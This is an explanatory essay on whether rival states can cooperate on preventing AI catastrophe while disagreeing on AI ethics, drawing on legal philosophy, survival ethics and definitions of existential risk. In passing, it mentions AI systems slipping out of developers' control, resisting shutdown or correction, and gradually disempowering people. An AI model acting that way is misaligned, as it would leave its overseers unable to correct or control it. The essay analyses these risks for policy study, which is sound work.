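# Avoiding AI catastrophe as common ground between states that disagree on AI ethics

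## The claim that states can agree on AI safety without agreeing on AI ethics

Governments disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) should treat people and whose values it should follow. The *common-ground claim* is that they can work together to prevent AI catastrophes without first settling these disagreements, because cultures disagree less about avoiding catastrophe than about ethics. The claim matters in practice, since Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint lists of red lines (AI behaviours or uses they want to rule out altogether), and the United States and China held talks on AI in 2026.

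*AI ethics* covers questions such as whether it is fair for a bank's software to refuse loans to one ethnic group more often than another, and whether the police may run face recognition on everyone who walks through a railway station. People who know all the technical facts can still disagree about both.

*AI safety* has several meanings, and the common-ground claim depends on a narrow one, which is preventing severe, large-scale harm from AI, whether by accident, misuse or loss of control. For example, an amateur could misuse a model by having it coach them through making a dangerous virus, or operators could lose the ability to correct a system or shut it down.

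Stated carefully, the common-ground claim is three claims:

1. One can define AI safety without first settling contested questions of ethics.
2. Nearly all states and traditions share its aim.
3. States can cooperate on the strength of that shared aim while they go on disagreeing about ethics.

Any one of these could fail while the others hold. If a definition of catastrophe includes a view about freedom or dignity, the ethical disagreement carries over into the safety agreement. Two governments might also define catastrophe the same way, both fear it, and still refuse a deal because each expects the other to cheat.

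Brian Tse, a policy affiliate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an early version of the claim in a 2019 talk. He named accidents, misuse and racing (laboratories dropping precautions to stay ahead of one another) as risks on which China and the West could coordinate, and he pointed to existing cooperation. After an early computer worm attacked an American company in 1989, security specialists set up FIRST to share information about such incidents; Tse counted ten American and eight Chinese members. Both governments had also paid for a nuclear security centre in Beijing. Near the end he said he had left out industrial espionage, the fusion of civil and military work, and civil liberties, each of which he thought needed its own discussion. He also left open how anyone could verify that a rival had not used a given AI technology. The talk therefore assumes that safety can be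 discussed separately from ethics, and gives no reason to accept this to a listener who thinks that civil liberties belong in any discussion of AI in China.

### Cooperation without shared principles

In 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu, a team from Cambridge and Beijing, published a fuller case in both English and Chinese. They asked how Europe and North America could cooperate with East Asia on the ethics and governance of AI as a whole, not only on safety.

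Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues argue that misunderstanding contributes more to mistrust between states, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. One of their examples is the translation of the Chinese government's 2017 development plan for AI. In an English version, China was to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, told a summit that the Chinese would dominate the industry by then. The former diplomat Fu Ying objected that China meant to become *a* global centre and had never said the only one, as Miranda Gabbott recounts in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Another example is the common Western assumption that Chinese companies may collect whatever data they like. In 2019 the Chinese government reportedly banned more than 100 apps for breaches of privacy, while the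 United States, Gabbott adds, has no federal law that covers all kinds of data. Western commentators also often imagine China's social credit system as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues describe it as a patchwork of separate schemes, in which financial institutions issue most of the scores.

These examples show that outsiders have exaggerated particular differences, but not how much of the mistrust comes from error, which would have to be measured. The team accepts that deep disagreements will remain, for instance over the relation between the individual and the state. The argument also complicates the common-ground claim, because if Chinese and Western views on privacy are closer than they look, ethics is less contested than the claim supposes and differs less from safety in that respect.

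The team next argues that cooperation does not require agreement on every area of AI. Different cultures weigh the trade-offs in health care differently, and regional rules for medical AI can reflect that. Regional rules are not enough for military systems that react faster than people can think, because these systems could escalate a crisis for everyone. In a summary for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the team gave safety standards as an example of a subject that needs global consensus, unlike areas where cultural variation deserves protection. The team also argues that people from several cultures should help decide which subjects belong in each category.

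Finally, people who differ on principle can agree on practice. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus, in which each party supports the same norm for its own reasons. Human rights are the standard example. Buddhist and Western thinkers see the individual's place in the universe very differently, but both can arrive at the same rights. Critics reply that a norm acceptable to everyone may be too vague to guide anyone, or may fail under strain. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues think a norm with several independent justifications is sturdier than a norm with one. That seems right when each party actually believes its own justification, but the critics have the stronger argument when a government signs for convenience.

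The team mentions safety in the narrow sense only briefly. Among their proposals for joint research, they suggest that agreements to avoid threats to safety and security may be an easier place to start, because safety and security matter in every culture. This is close to the common-ground claim, but they do not argue for it at length. They also raise a possibility that would weaken the claim. If developers one day build systems far more capable than people, keeping those systems safe may mean building human values into them, and the world would then need more agreement on values, and more urgently.

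The team left most questions of power to later research, but Ó hÉigeartaigh was blunter about them when he spoke to Gabbott. He told her that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies, and he worried that talk of staying ahead of China serves to justify moving faster than would be ideal. If he is right, better translations will have a limited effect, because some of the people who repeat the misunderstanding profit from it.

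### Agreement on results and agreement on words

Lawyers thought about agreement without shared principles before AI researchers did. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described it as an ordinary method of courts. People in a legal dispute agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave out any theory larger than the case requires. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges might agree that a city cannot ban a certain march without resolving their disagreement over whether free speech matters because it serves democracy or because it is part of personal freedom.

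*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also applies the term to agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech" or "equality under the law". These agreements help people write a constitution when they are far from agreeing on what its phrases will require, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices then let them live under it.

A declaration that AI should be safe is an agreement on words, because each government can decide for itself what "safe" means. Governments would agree on practice if they adopted a rule that no company may release a model until it has passed a certain test. They could accept that rule for quite different reasons and still all know what it requires.

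Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy in 2021. They applied it to a dispute between researchers, not states. Some researchers worked on present harms such as biased algorithms, and others on the dangers of much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps set their dispute aside when they were unlikely to resolve it soon and a practical problem was urgent. For example, both camps might want scientists to take more care over publishing work that others could misuse. The first camp might be worried about disinformation and the abuse of vulnerable people, and the second about the consequences of developing advanced AI in the open.

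They acknowledged that such an agreement has weaknesses. It can break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It is a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. They also admitted that the proposal presupposes that AI policy is urgent, which a sceptic could deny. In the worst case they described, the parties sloppily agree on a phrase such as "responsible AI" and stop arguing about their principles, but get no policy in return.

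Applying the idea to states raises a further difficulty that judges and researchers don't face in the same form. A judge has to decide the case, and the legal system then applies the decision. Rival governments can leave a question undecided for decades, and if they do decide it, usually no court can hold them to the result.

### Ethics also looks agreed in the abstract

Everyone seems to want to avoid disaster, but everyone also seems to want AI to be fair, which makes it harder to argue that states agree on safety but not on ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for ethical guidelines on AI released up to April 2019 and found 84 documents from companies, governments, universities, professional bodies and others. Two researchers independently coded the texts and identified eleven principles.

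| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm; includes safety and security) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the five most common each appear in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues saw a convergence emerging around them. The convergence looked weaker on closer reading, because the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, which issues and actors they applied to, and how to put them into practice. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly wanted audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. On responsibility, some guidelines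 named developers and others named designers or industry, and they disagreed over whether an AI system itself could be held accountable. Some principles also conflict with each other. For example, a developer may want larger and more varied datasets to make a system less biased, which is in tension with giving people more control over their own data.

The table also includes safety, as part of non-maleficence, which ranks below transparency and fairness. The ranking shows little, because a document can mention a value without endorsing anything definite, and the harms these documents describe are mainly discrimination, invasion of privacy and bodily injury, with little about catastrophe. Still, the count is no evidence that safety is more widely accepted than transparency or fairness.

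The sample is seriously limited for any question about China and the West. Of the 84 documents, 34 come from the United States and Britain and none from a Chinese issuer, and the search covered only English, German, French, Italian and Greek. A group of leading Chinese institutes and companies published the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, too late for inclusion, though RealKM (2019) judged them consistent with the eleven principles. But as Gabbott points out, the Chinese state has used AI to watch its minorities, even though the Beijing principles include respect for privacy, dignity and freedom.

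Two years later, on 23 November 2021, governments themselves agreed on a text when UNESCO's members adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). All 193 members, including China, supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. It left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and has since announced that it will leave again, according to a Chinese news report, 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026).

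Much of the Recommendation is as general as the guidelines that came before it, but one sentence, in paragraph 26, specifically states that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The next paragraph, on safety, is vaguer. It calls for avoiding, preventing and eliminating unwanted harms throughout a system's life, but it sets no threshold and does not mention weapons or loss of control. In this text at least, states were more definite about a contested question of ethics than about safety.

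The practical effect of the definite sentence is less clear. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for the agency on the text, called these technologies invasive but named no country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Paragraph 26 does not define mass surveillance, and states apply the whole Recommendation voluntarily. A government can therefore agree to the sentence and keep its cameras by calling their use ordinary policing. The states have reached Sunstein's agreement on words without yet settling anything about practice.

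### Five levels of agreement

Part of the appeal of the common-ground claim comes from comparing safety and ethics at different levels of detail, when a fair comparison would use the same level for both. Safety looks easier to agree on when people compare a general aim that no government would dispute, such as that AI must not kill millions, with a detailed ethical question, such as whether the police may scan faces at a demonstration. Ethics looks easier when the general aim is fair AI, which every government says it wants, and the detailed questions are who should test new models and who may stop a release, which could take years to negotiate.

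Five levels of agreement make that possible. The table gives an example of each from safety, with a counterpart from ethics.

| Level of agreement | Example from AI safety | Example from AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The outcome is bad | Losing control of a powerful AI system would be a disaster. | It is wrong for AI to discriminate. |
| 2. The risk is real | Systems now in development could slip out of their developers' control. | Hiring software now on sale puts some groups at a disadvantage. |
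| 3. Avoiding it is worth a stated cost | Developers should accept a three-month delay for testing, even if a rival gets ahead. | Employers should accept slower hiring so that a person can review each rejection. |
| 4. States should take these measures | No company may release a model that fails a specified test for loss of control. | No company may sell hiring software whose error rates differ between groups by more than a fixed amount. |
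| 5. Someone will check compliance | Foreign inspectors may see the test results and repeat the tests. | Outside auditors may examine the software and its records. |

The commitments become harder to make further down the table. Anyone can agree that a disaster would be bad, but the third row requires a government to give something up, and the fifth requires it to allow outside inspection. A treaty or declaration belongs in the lowest row that its parties have really accepted. Opinion surveys seldom cover more than the first two or three rows.

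But parties don't have to pass through the levels in order, and Sunstein's argument suggests that some will skip levels. Suppose two states both require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. One fears that AI will help terrorists design a virus. The other thinks that is far-fetched and worries about careless laboratories instead. They agree on the measure without agreeing that the AI risk is real. The agreement could last a long time, or it could break down the first time somebody proposes extending it to AI models.

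UNESCO's Recommendation has a different gap. Its members agreed that discriminatory and intrusive AI is bad and that the dangers are real. They also endorsed some measures, including the sentence on social scoring and a call for ethical impact assessments. The third level requires states to accept sacrifices, but the members said almost the opposite in the preamble, which includes an assurance that dealing with risks should not hamper innovation. UNESCO asks states to report regularly on their own progress, according to UN News (2021), but this is much weaker than inspection. So 193 states, including China, agreed on AI ethics measures on paper, without accepting any sacrifices. If safety is easier to agree on than ethics, safety agreements between the same states should go further, or at least bind them more firmly.

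## Whether survival is a value that every tradition shares

People who expect states to agree on safety more easily than on ethics usually reason that everybody wants to survive. But "survival" can mean three things. A person wants to go on living, a people or a government wants to last, and some people also care whether there will be human beings in the far future. These wishes often conflict. A soldier who dies for a country gives up his own life to help the country last, and a government that starves its own villages to stay in power survives at the expense of its people. The survival of the species is also distinct from the survival of any state, since humans have outlived nearly every state that ever existed.

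Survival can mean the survival of a person, a state or the species. The distinction is easy to forget because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would end all three, but it matters for smaller catastrophes and for measures that protect the species while putting a particular government at risk.

### Hart's minimum content of natural law

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued for survival as a common aim in *Laws and Morals*, chapter nine of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He wanted to know what remained of natural law, the doctrine that reason can discover principles which human laws must respect. Its classical form assumed that everything in nature has a proper end, as an acorn's is to become an oak. Philosophers disagreed about the proper end of human life. Aristotle included the cultivation of the intellect in it, and Aquinas included the knowledge of God, but both treated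 survival as only its most basic part. Hart kept that part and dropped the rest, as he thought Thomas Hobbes and David Hume had done before him.

He also dropped the idea that nature intends people to survive. Most people want to live most of the time, and he treated this as a plain fact that could have been otherwise. He thought this fact special for two reasons. First, much of our language depends on it, since words like "danger", "harm" and "disease" would lose their sense if people had no general wish to live. Second, anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they mean to live, because the question is about a society and not a "suicide club".

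The second reason shows only what people must assume once they have joined a certain discussion. A person who doesn't care about survival can stay out of that discussion, so the reason is no evidence that everyone shares the aim. Hart's claim that the aim is widespread rests on ordinary observation of what people want.

He then added five facts about human beings, which he called truisms. Each gives people who want to survive a reason to have rules of a certain kind.

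| Fact about human beings | What people need because of it |
|---|---|
| They can easily hurt and kill each other. | Rules against violence |
| They are roughly equal in strength, and even the strongest must sleep. | A system of mutual restraint and compromise |
| They are neither angels nor devils. | The same restraints, which angels would not need and devils would not keep |
| Food, clothing and shelter are scarce, and people must divide the work of producing them. | Some form of property, and rules that make exchanges and promises binding |
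| Many of them are short-sighted or weak-willed. | Sanctions, so that those who obey do not lose out to those who cheat |

Hart argued that any society that is to last needs rules to protect persons, property and promises, though much else in its law and morals may be specific to that society. He stressed that this need depends on facts about people that could have been different. People with shells might need no rule against killing, and people who took their food from the air, like plants, might manage without property.

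Hart qualified his argument in ways that make it hard to apply to states. For example, he accepted that a lasting society must protect some of its members but need not protect all. Slave-owning societies protected the masters, and Hart also mentioned Nazi Germany and South Africa. People can therefore share the wish to survive without caring whether their neighbours survive.

Hart's other point concerns equality. Individuals are roughly equal, but states have differed enormously in strength. Hart thought this was why organised sanctions between states had been impossible for centuries, and why international law had kept to matters that states did not regard as vital. He left open whether atomic weapons would make states more equal once every state had them. Controls on the most powerful AI systems would be a vital matter for any state that builds such systems, so they are the kind of issue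 that international law had avoided. A state that expected AI to put it permanently ahead of all the others would be like Hart's giant among pygmies, with little to gain from mutual restraint.

His argument is also limited to living people and the societies they form, and does not extend to the species. It would apply just as well to a generation that had decided to have no children, because its members would still need protection from each other.

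### Hobbes and Bok on people and groups

Hobbes also began with the individual, arguing in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power over them live in fear of violent death, so each has reason to seek peace when others will do the same. *Moral Epistemology*, a chapter from the US National Academies, contrasts several accounts of why people's moral views might converge, including collective self-interest in Hobbes, natural rights in Locke and general benevolence in Hume. Hobbes's account is attractive for diplomacy because it does not require rivals to wish each other well.

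Hobbes's argument for valuing survival gives much less support to the survival of a regime than to the survival of its subjects. He thought that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, and that someone whose ruler has lost a war may submit to the conqueror and live. For an ordinary subject, then, domination by a rival is far better than death. But rulers negotiate agreements on AI, and a defeated ruler may see it differently.

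Hobbes noticed that rulers, like individuals without a government, have no common power above them. He thought the rulers' condition caused less misery, because a state armed against its neighbours still lets its own subjects work in safety. That may have been true of the wars he knew, but borders would give people little protection from an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody could shut down.

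The philosopher Sissela Bok came closer to the problem of agreement between cultures in her book *Common Values* (1995). She looked for values that people could share across national, ethnic and religious boundaries, and kept the list short on purpose. Ethics Sage's *The Search for a Common Set of Moral Values* gives its three parts:

- basic duties of care and reciprocity
- limits on violence, deceit and betrayal
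- procedures and standards of justice for settling conflicts

According to Open Library's description of *Common Values*, Bok holds that even the simplest communities had to work out certain values in order to thrive and survive as groups. She thus uses survival to explain the values and does not list it among them. She also means the group's own survival, and a group can follow all these values at home while making war on its neighbours. Bok hoped to extend them as a starting point for negotiation and cooperation across boundaries. They may matter most after two states have agreed on what they fear, when each must decide whether to believe the other's promises.

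Some comparative evidence supports her claim about groups. A researcher quoted in ArtsJournal's *Research* reviewed ethnographic accounts of 60 societies with colleagues and found seven kinds of behaviour that people always considered good: loving one's family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to authority, being fair and respecting property. None of the seven is about humanity as a whole. Two of them, bravery and helping one's group, can require people to risk their lives.

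The American political theorist Michael Walzer also believed in a shared minimum but expected less from it. According to Virvidakis's *Moral Minimalism in the Political Realm*, Walzer thought that most people can understand each other's basic use of words like "justice" and "truth", as if they had a "moral Esperanto". He denied that anyone could build a full universal ethics on this, because people eventually have to return to the richer meanings those words have in their own societies. If he is right, two governments can easily tell each other that mass death would be terrible, but each will need its own ideas of freedom and order to decide what to give up to prevent it.

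### Jonas and the duty to the species

Unlike Hart, Hobbes, Bok and Walzer, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued directly that the human species must go on. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) began by claiming that the rules of all earlier ethics, such as loving one's neighbour, covered only people who were alive at the same time and had dealings with each other. Those rules were enough while human power was small. Farmers could plough the same earth every year without damaging nature as a whole. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up over time and may be irreversible, so people can now destroy the conditions that later generations need to live.

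He then asked whether existing moral theory forbids this, using Immanuel Kant's test as his example. Kant required people to act only on principles that they could consistently want everyone to follow. Jonas saw no inconsistency in wanting humanity to end some day, or in wanting present people to be happy even if later people would never exist as a result. He did not base the duty on happiness either, because he held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. He therefore thought the duty needed a metaphysical foundation, a claim about what is good in the nature of things. One of his wordings of the duty was "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

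Jonas worked out the foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Young, in *Hans Jonas*, summarises it as a "volition" in nature towards the evolution of conscious life, which is good in itself, so nobody may ever put the existence of human life at stake. The publisher's description in Chicago Reference's *The Imperative of Responsibility* calls this a secular doctrine. But Jonas revived a version of the purposes in nature that Hart had discarded as too metaphysical for modern minds. Hart assumed so little that he could expect wide agreement, but his assumptions do not cover the survival of the species. Jonas's argument does, but it depends on a premise that many people, secular and religious, would reject.

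An obvious objection is that people who do not exist yet have no rights, so nobody can owe them anything. Philosophy World Democracy reports that Jonas wanted responsibility to be independent of rights and reciprocity. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, explains that his model was parents' care for their children, who can give nothing in return. The model shows that people can have duties without reciprocity, but not that there must be future people, because parents owe care to a child who exists, and most of us don't think anyone is obliged to have one.

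Hart's ordinary wish to live is reason enough to oppose a sudden catastrophe in the near future, which would kill people who are now alive. A further premise about the species is needed when a danger would arrive only after everyone now living has died. It is also needed when a government has to decide how much more to spend on preventing extinction than on preventing the deaths of nine people in ten.

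Jonas's wording could also support opposing positions. In another version of the imperative, he asked for the permanence of "genuine human life", and he wrote that the people of the future should be worthy of the human name. In the same essay, he worried that drugs and electrodes could turn responsible people into "programmed behavior systems". One government might decide that life under another's AI surveillance was no longer genuine human life. It could then cite Jonas in refusing a safety agreement that made such a future more likely, while its rival cited the simpler wording about humanity's continuation.

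### People who put something else first

Many traditions honour people who chose to die. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides almost every commandment, but the Talmud names three things that a person should normally die rather than do: idolatry, murder and forbidden sexual relations. The Confucian philosopher Mencius said that he liked both fish and bear's paw but would take the bear's paw if he could have only one, and that he would likewise choose righteousness over life. Both traditions rank life very high but put something above it. However, these choices concern a person's own life, and martyrs often hope that their sacrifice will help their community last.

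People can also put honour above survival. Even Hobbes admitted that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged. Near the end of the Second World War, Japanese propaganda urged the whole nation to die like shattered jewels rather than surrender. When the emperor announced the surrender in August 1945, he said that further fighting would destroy the Japanese nation and lead to the extinction of human civilisation. He also assured his subjects that the imperial state had been preserved. Japan's leaders chose survival in the end, but they had held out for some time, partly to save the throne, while many of their people died.

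Many Christians and Muslims expect God to end the present world, but this gives them no permission to end it themselves, so their belief is a weaker counterexample to survival as a shared value than it seems. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, a believer who is holding a palm seedling when the last hour comes should plant it if he can. Expecting the world to end might still make someone less willing to make sacrifices to protect people in the very distant future. A few groups have gone much further, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which preached a coming apocalyptic war and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such groups show that not everyone wants humanity to survive, but they also give states a reason to cooperate against them.

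Antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into the world, disagree with Jonas directly. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the South African philosopher David Benatar argued that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be best if people stopped having children and humanity died out. He did not recommend killing anyone, since people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live. An antinatalist can therefore support every measure against a deadly AI catastrophe and still see nothing bad in the absence of future generations. Jonas had already conceded that this position does not contradict itself.

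The hardest case for the common-ground claim is the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated it in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell held that if the only choice were between communist rule and the end of the human race, communist rule would be the lesser evil. Hook replied that survival was not worth every sacrifice, and that the West would invite blackmail if it behaved as though it were. Russell, who was British, and Hook, who was American, were both secular opponents of Soviet communism, so their disagreement did not come from a difference between civilisations.

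The slogan also leaves unclear who would die. People may choose death for themselves, but in a nuclear war they would be choosing it for billions of others, including those who already lived under communism. Jonas wrote in 1973 that nobody could any longer say "Let justice be done, and may the world perish", even as rhetoric, because the world now really might perish. But people had already been using the slogan, which expresses a very similar idea, for years.

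### When both sides value survival equally

The best reply to the cases of the martyrs and the duellists is that a value can be nearly universal without being supreme. Hart claimed only that most people want to live most of the time, and neither he nor Mencius nor the rabbis claimed that people want this more than anything else. States can cooperate if survival matters a great deal to all of them and the agreement does not require any of them to give up too much of something else. This reply seems right, but the states must still settle what to give up, which is the third of the five levels of agreement, and two states may judge that sacrifice differently even if they care about survival equally.

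Suppose a long pause in developing the most capable AI would cut the chance of human extinction from 5% to 1%. It would also give a state's rival time to catch up, and so raise the rival's chance of dominating that state from 10% to 20%. Two states accept these figures. Both rate extinction at −100 on a scale where the present situation is 0, and they differ only over how bad domination would be.

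| | A state that puts domination at −20 | A state that puts domination at −60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without the policy | (5% × −100) + (10% × −20) = −7 | (5% × −100) + (10% × −60) = −11 |
| Expected value with the policy | (1% × −100) + (20% × −20) = −5 | (1% × −100) + (20% × −60) = −13 |
| Better choice | Adopt it | Refuse it |

Lowering the chance of extinction by 4 percentage points gains 4 units, and raising the chance of domination by 10 points loses one tenth of whatever number the state gives to domination. The gain and the loss are equal when domination stands at −40, so the policy is worth taking only if the state considers domination less bad than that. The state that refuses the policy still considers extinction much worse than domination, but the policy would add more than twice as much risk of domination as it would remove of extinction.

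The number a state gives to domination may come from its political philosophy, but it can just as easily come from a history of foreign occupation or from leaders who expect to lose their positions or their lives. Within the same country, Hobbes's ordinary subject might put domination at −20 while his sovereign puts it at −60. States that agree on every value can also disagree about the policy because they estimate the probabilities differently. If a government believed that the policy would cut the chance of extinction only from 1.5% to 1%, the dividing line would move from −40 to −5, and even the first state in the table would refuse.

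By the same arithmetic, negotiators could change a state's answer without changing its values. If both rivals paused and could check on each other, the chance of domination might rise by 4 points instead of 10. The dividing line would then be at −100, and every state that considers domination less bad than extinction would accept. If the chance rose by only 2 points, the line would be at −200, and even a government that believed in "better dead than red" and put domination at −120 would have reason to sign.

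## Whether catastrophe can be defined without contested values

The two states in that example disagreed about how bad domination would be, but both treated it as separate from extinction. But some of the best-known definitions of existential risk count a permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. Under such a definition, a government that refused a pause because it feared domination could argue that it, too, was preventing an existential catastrophe. So whether governments can define AI safety without first settling contested questions of ethics depends a good deal on the wording they choose.

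### Extinction and lost potential

The most widely used definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half is close to a factual test, since people with very different politics would agree on whether anyone was still alive. The second half requires a value judgment, because nobody can say how much potential humanity has lost without a view of what it could have become and which of those futures were worth having.

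One of Bostrom's categories of existential risk, "shrieks", covers futures in which humanity's advanced successors achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. He acknowledged that we cannot tell which futures belong there unless we know what is desirable. One example was a small group that controls the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) and shapes the world to its own peculiar values. By contrast, he thought a ten-year Nazi-style empire would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could recover from it.

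Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides existential risks into four classes. The classes use the idea of technological maturity, which means having nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible.

- *Human extinction:* humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation:* humanity survives but never reaches it.
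- *Flawed realisation:* humanity reaches it, but in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
- *Subsequent ruination:* humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

He said that extinction and stagnation rest on purely descriptive criteria, while the other two classes need a value judgement. The criteria are descriptive, but they can still express a contested view. Calling it a catastrophe if humanity stops short of the most advanced technology is a value judgement, even though whether it has stopped short is a matter of fact. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that this definition would treat a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress as the same kind of disaster as extinction in a nuclear war.

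Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes this definition. Such a catastrophe can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord did not specify the best future. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then discuss at length what it wants to become, a stage he called the Long Reflection.

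Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, concluded that "potential" is best understood here as *expected value*, where each possible future counts in proportion to its probability. Greaves also considered defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible. That definition seems wrong if a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that people overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so humanity would have lost hardly any potential.

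This solves her problem but makes the dependence on values easier to see. Suppose humanity's prospects were worth 100 before the takeover and would return to 100 after a successful revolt. A critic who values a future under the dictatorship at 5 calculates the expected value after the takeover as (99% × 5) + (1% × 100) = 5.95, a loss of about 94%. A supporter who values it at 90 gets 90.1, a loss of about 10%. They agree on the facts and probabilities, but only the critic considers the takeover an existential catastrophe.

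Even extinction is not simple to define. Bostrom and Greaves both define it broadly, and Greaves would not necessarily call it a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient kind of being, possibly an AI, replaced *Homo sapiens*. Few governments would accept that view, so "the death of all human beings" would be safer wording for an agreement between states. Greaves also notes that extinction gives the only purely descriptive definition of catastrophe in use, and that philosophers still dispute how bad extinction would be.

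Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at research institutes on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge, object to the whole approach. They argue that the leading definitions depend on three uncommon beliefs: that we should create as much well-being as possible, that humanity should develop into something beyond human, and that the far future usually matters more than the present. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the first belief. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord can postpone the discussion of values, because people need some idea of humanity's potential before they can identify threats to it, and calling a society a dystopia requires a value judgement. For example, someone who hopes to overcome human biology would see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone who fears new weapons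 would welcome it.

Bostrom had partly answered Cremer and Kemp in advance. He listed several other reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as duties to earlier generations, respect for God's creation and the preferences of people now alive. He also argued that if we are unsure what is valuable, we should preserve our ability to find out. These replies work well for extinction, which would end every human project, but less well for stagnation or dystopia, because people who want to keep their options open still have to decide which options are worth keeping. Cremer and Kemp accept most of this. They think nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction, and they propose studying the causes of extinction and mass death separately from the question of which futures are good. They also suggest that researchers could start with dystopias that most theories of value reject.

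### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

A definition can also specify how a catastrophe must happen. Ord used "catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and compares it with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made reasoned public debate almost impossible. Democratic and authoritarian governments both watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people stop believing officials, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together. Regional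 conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most of the early harms in this story (manipulation, surveillance, violations of rights) belong to AI ethics. If Kasirzadeh is right, governments that leave ethics out of their safety talks may leave out some of the causes of catastrophe. They can still agree on a definition, because everyone can recognise the final collapse as a disaster. The difficulty comes when they choose measures, which is the fourth of the five levels of agreement. One government might say that mass surveillance destroys the trust a society needs in a crisis, while another might say that it keeps society stable.

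Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The example supports her point about how fast a crisis can spread, but not her point about permanence, since societies recovered from the pandemic.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that hardly anyone fights back in gradual scenarios like hers, where each change reinforces the next. People organise, go on strike and elect different governments, so a slow decline could stop or reverse. That is good reason to think the scenario less likely, but not to rule it out. Jedlička also expects serious social conflict as AI spreads, which could make things worse or better.

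A gradual catastrophe need not include a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks already included "whimpers", in which the things we value fade away gradually but irrevocably.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formula that keeps the two routes apart:

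P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − P(recovery)) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe AI catastrophe and humanity would have a 95% chance of recovering from it. Catastrophe then adds 10% × 5% = 0.5% to the chance of permanent loss. If the chance of gradual permanent loss without any catastrophe is 2%, the total is 2.5%, and four fifths of it comes from gradual loss. A treaty against sudden disasters would not reduce that part, though it could still save an enormous number of lives.

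### Counting deaths and damage

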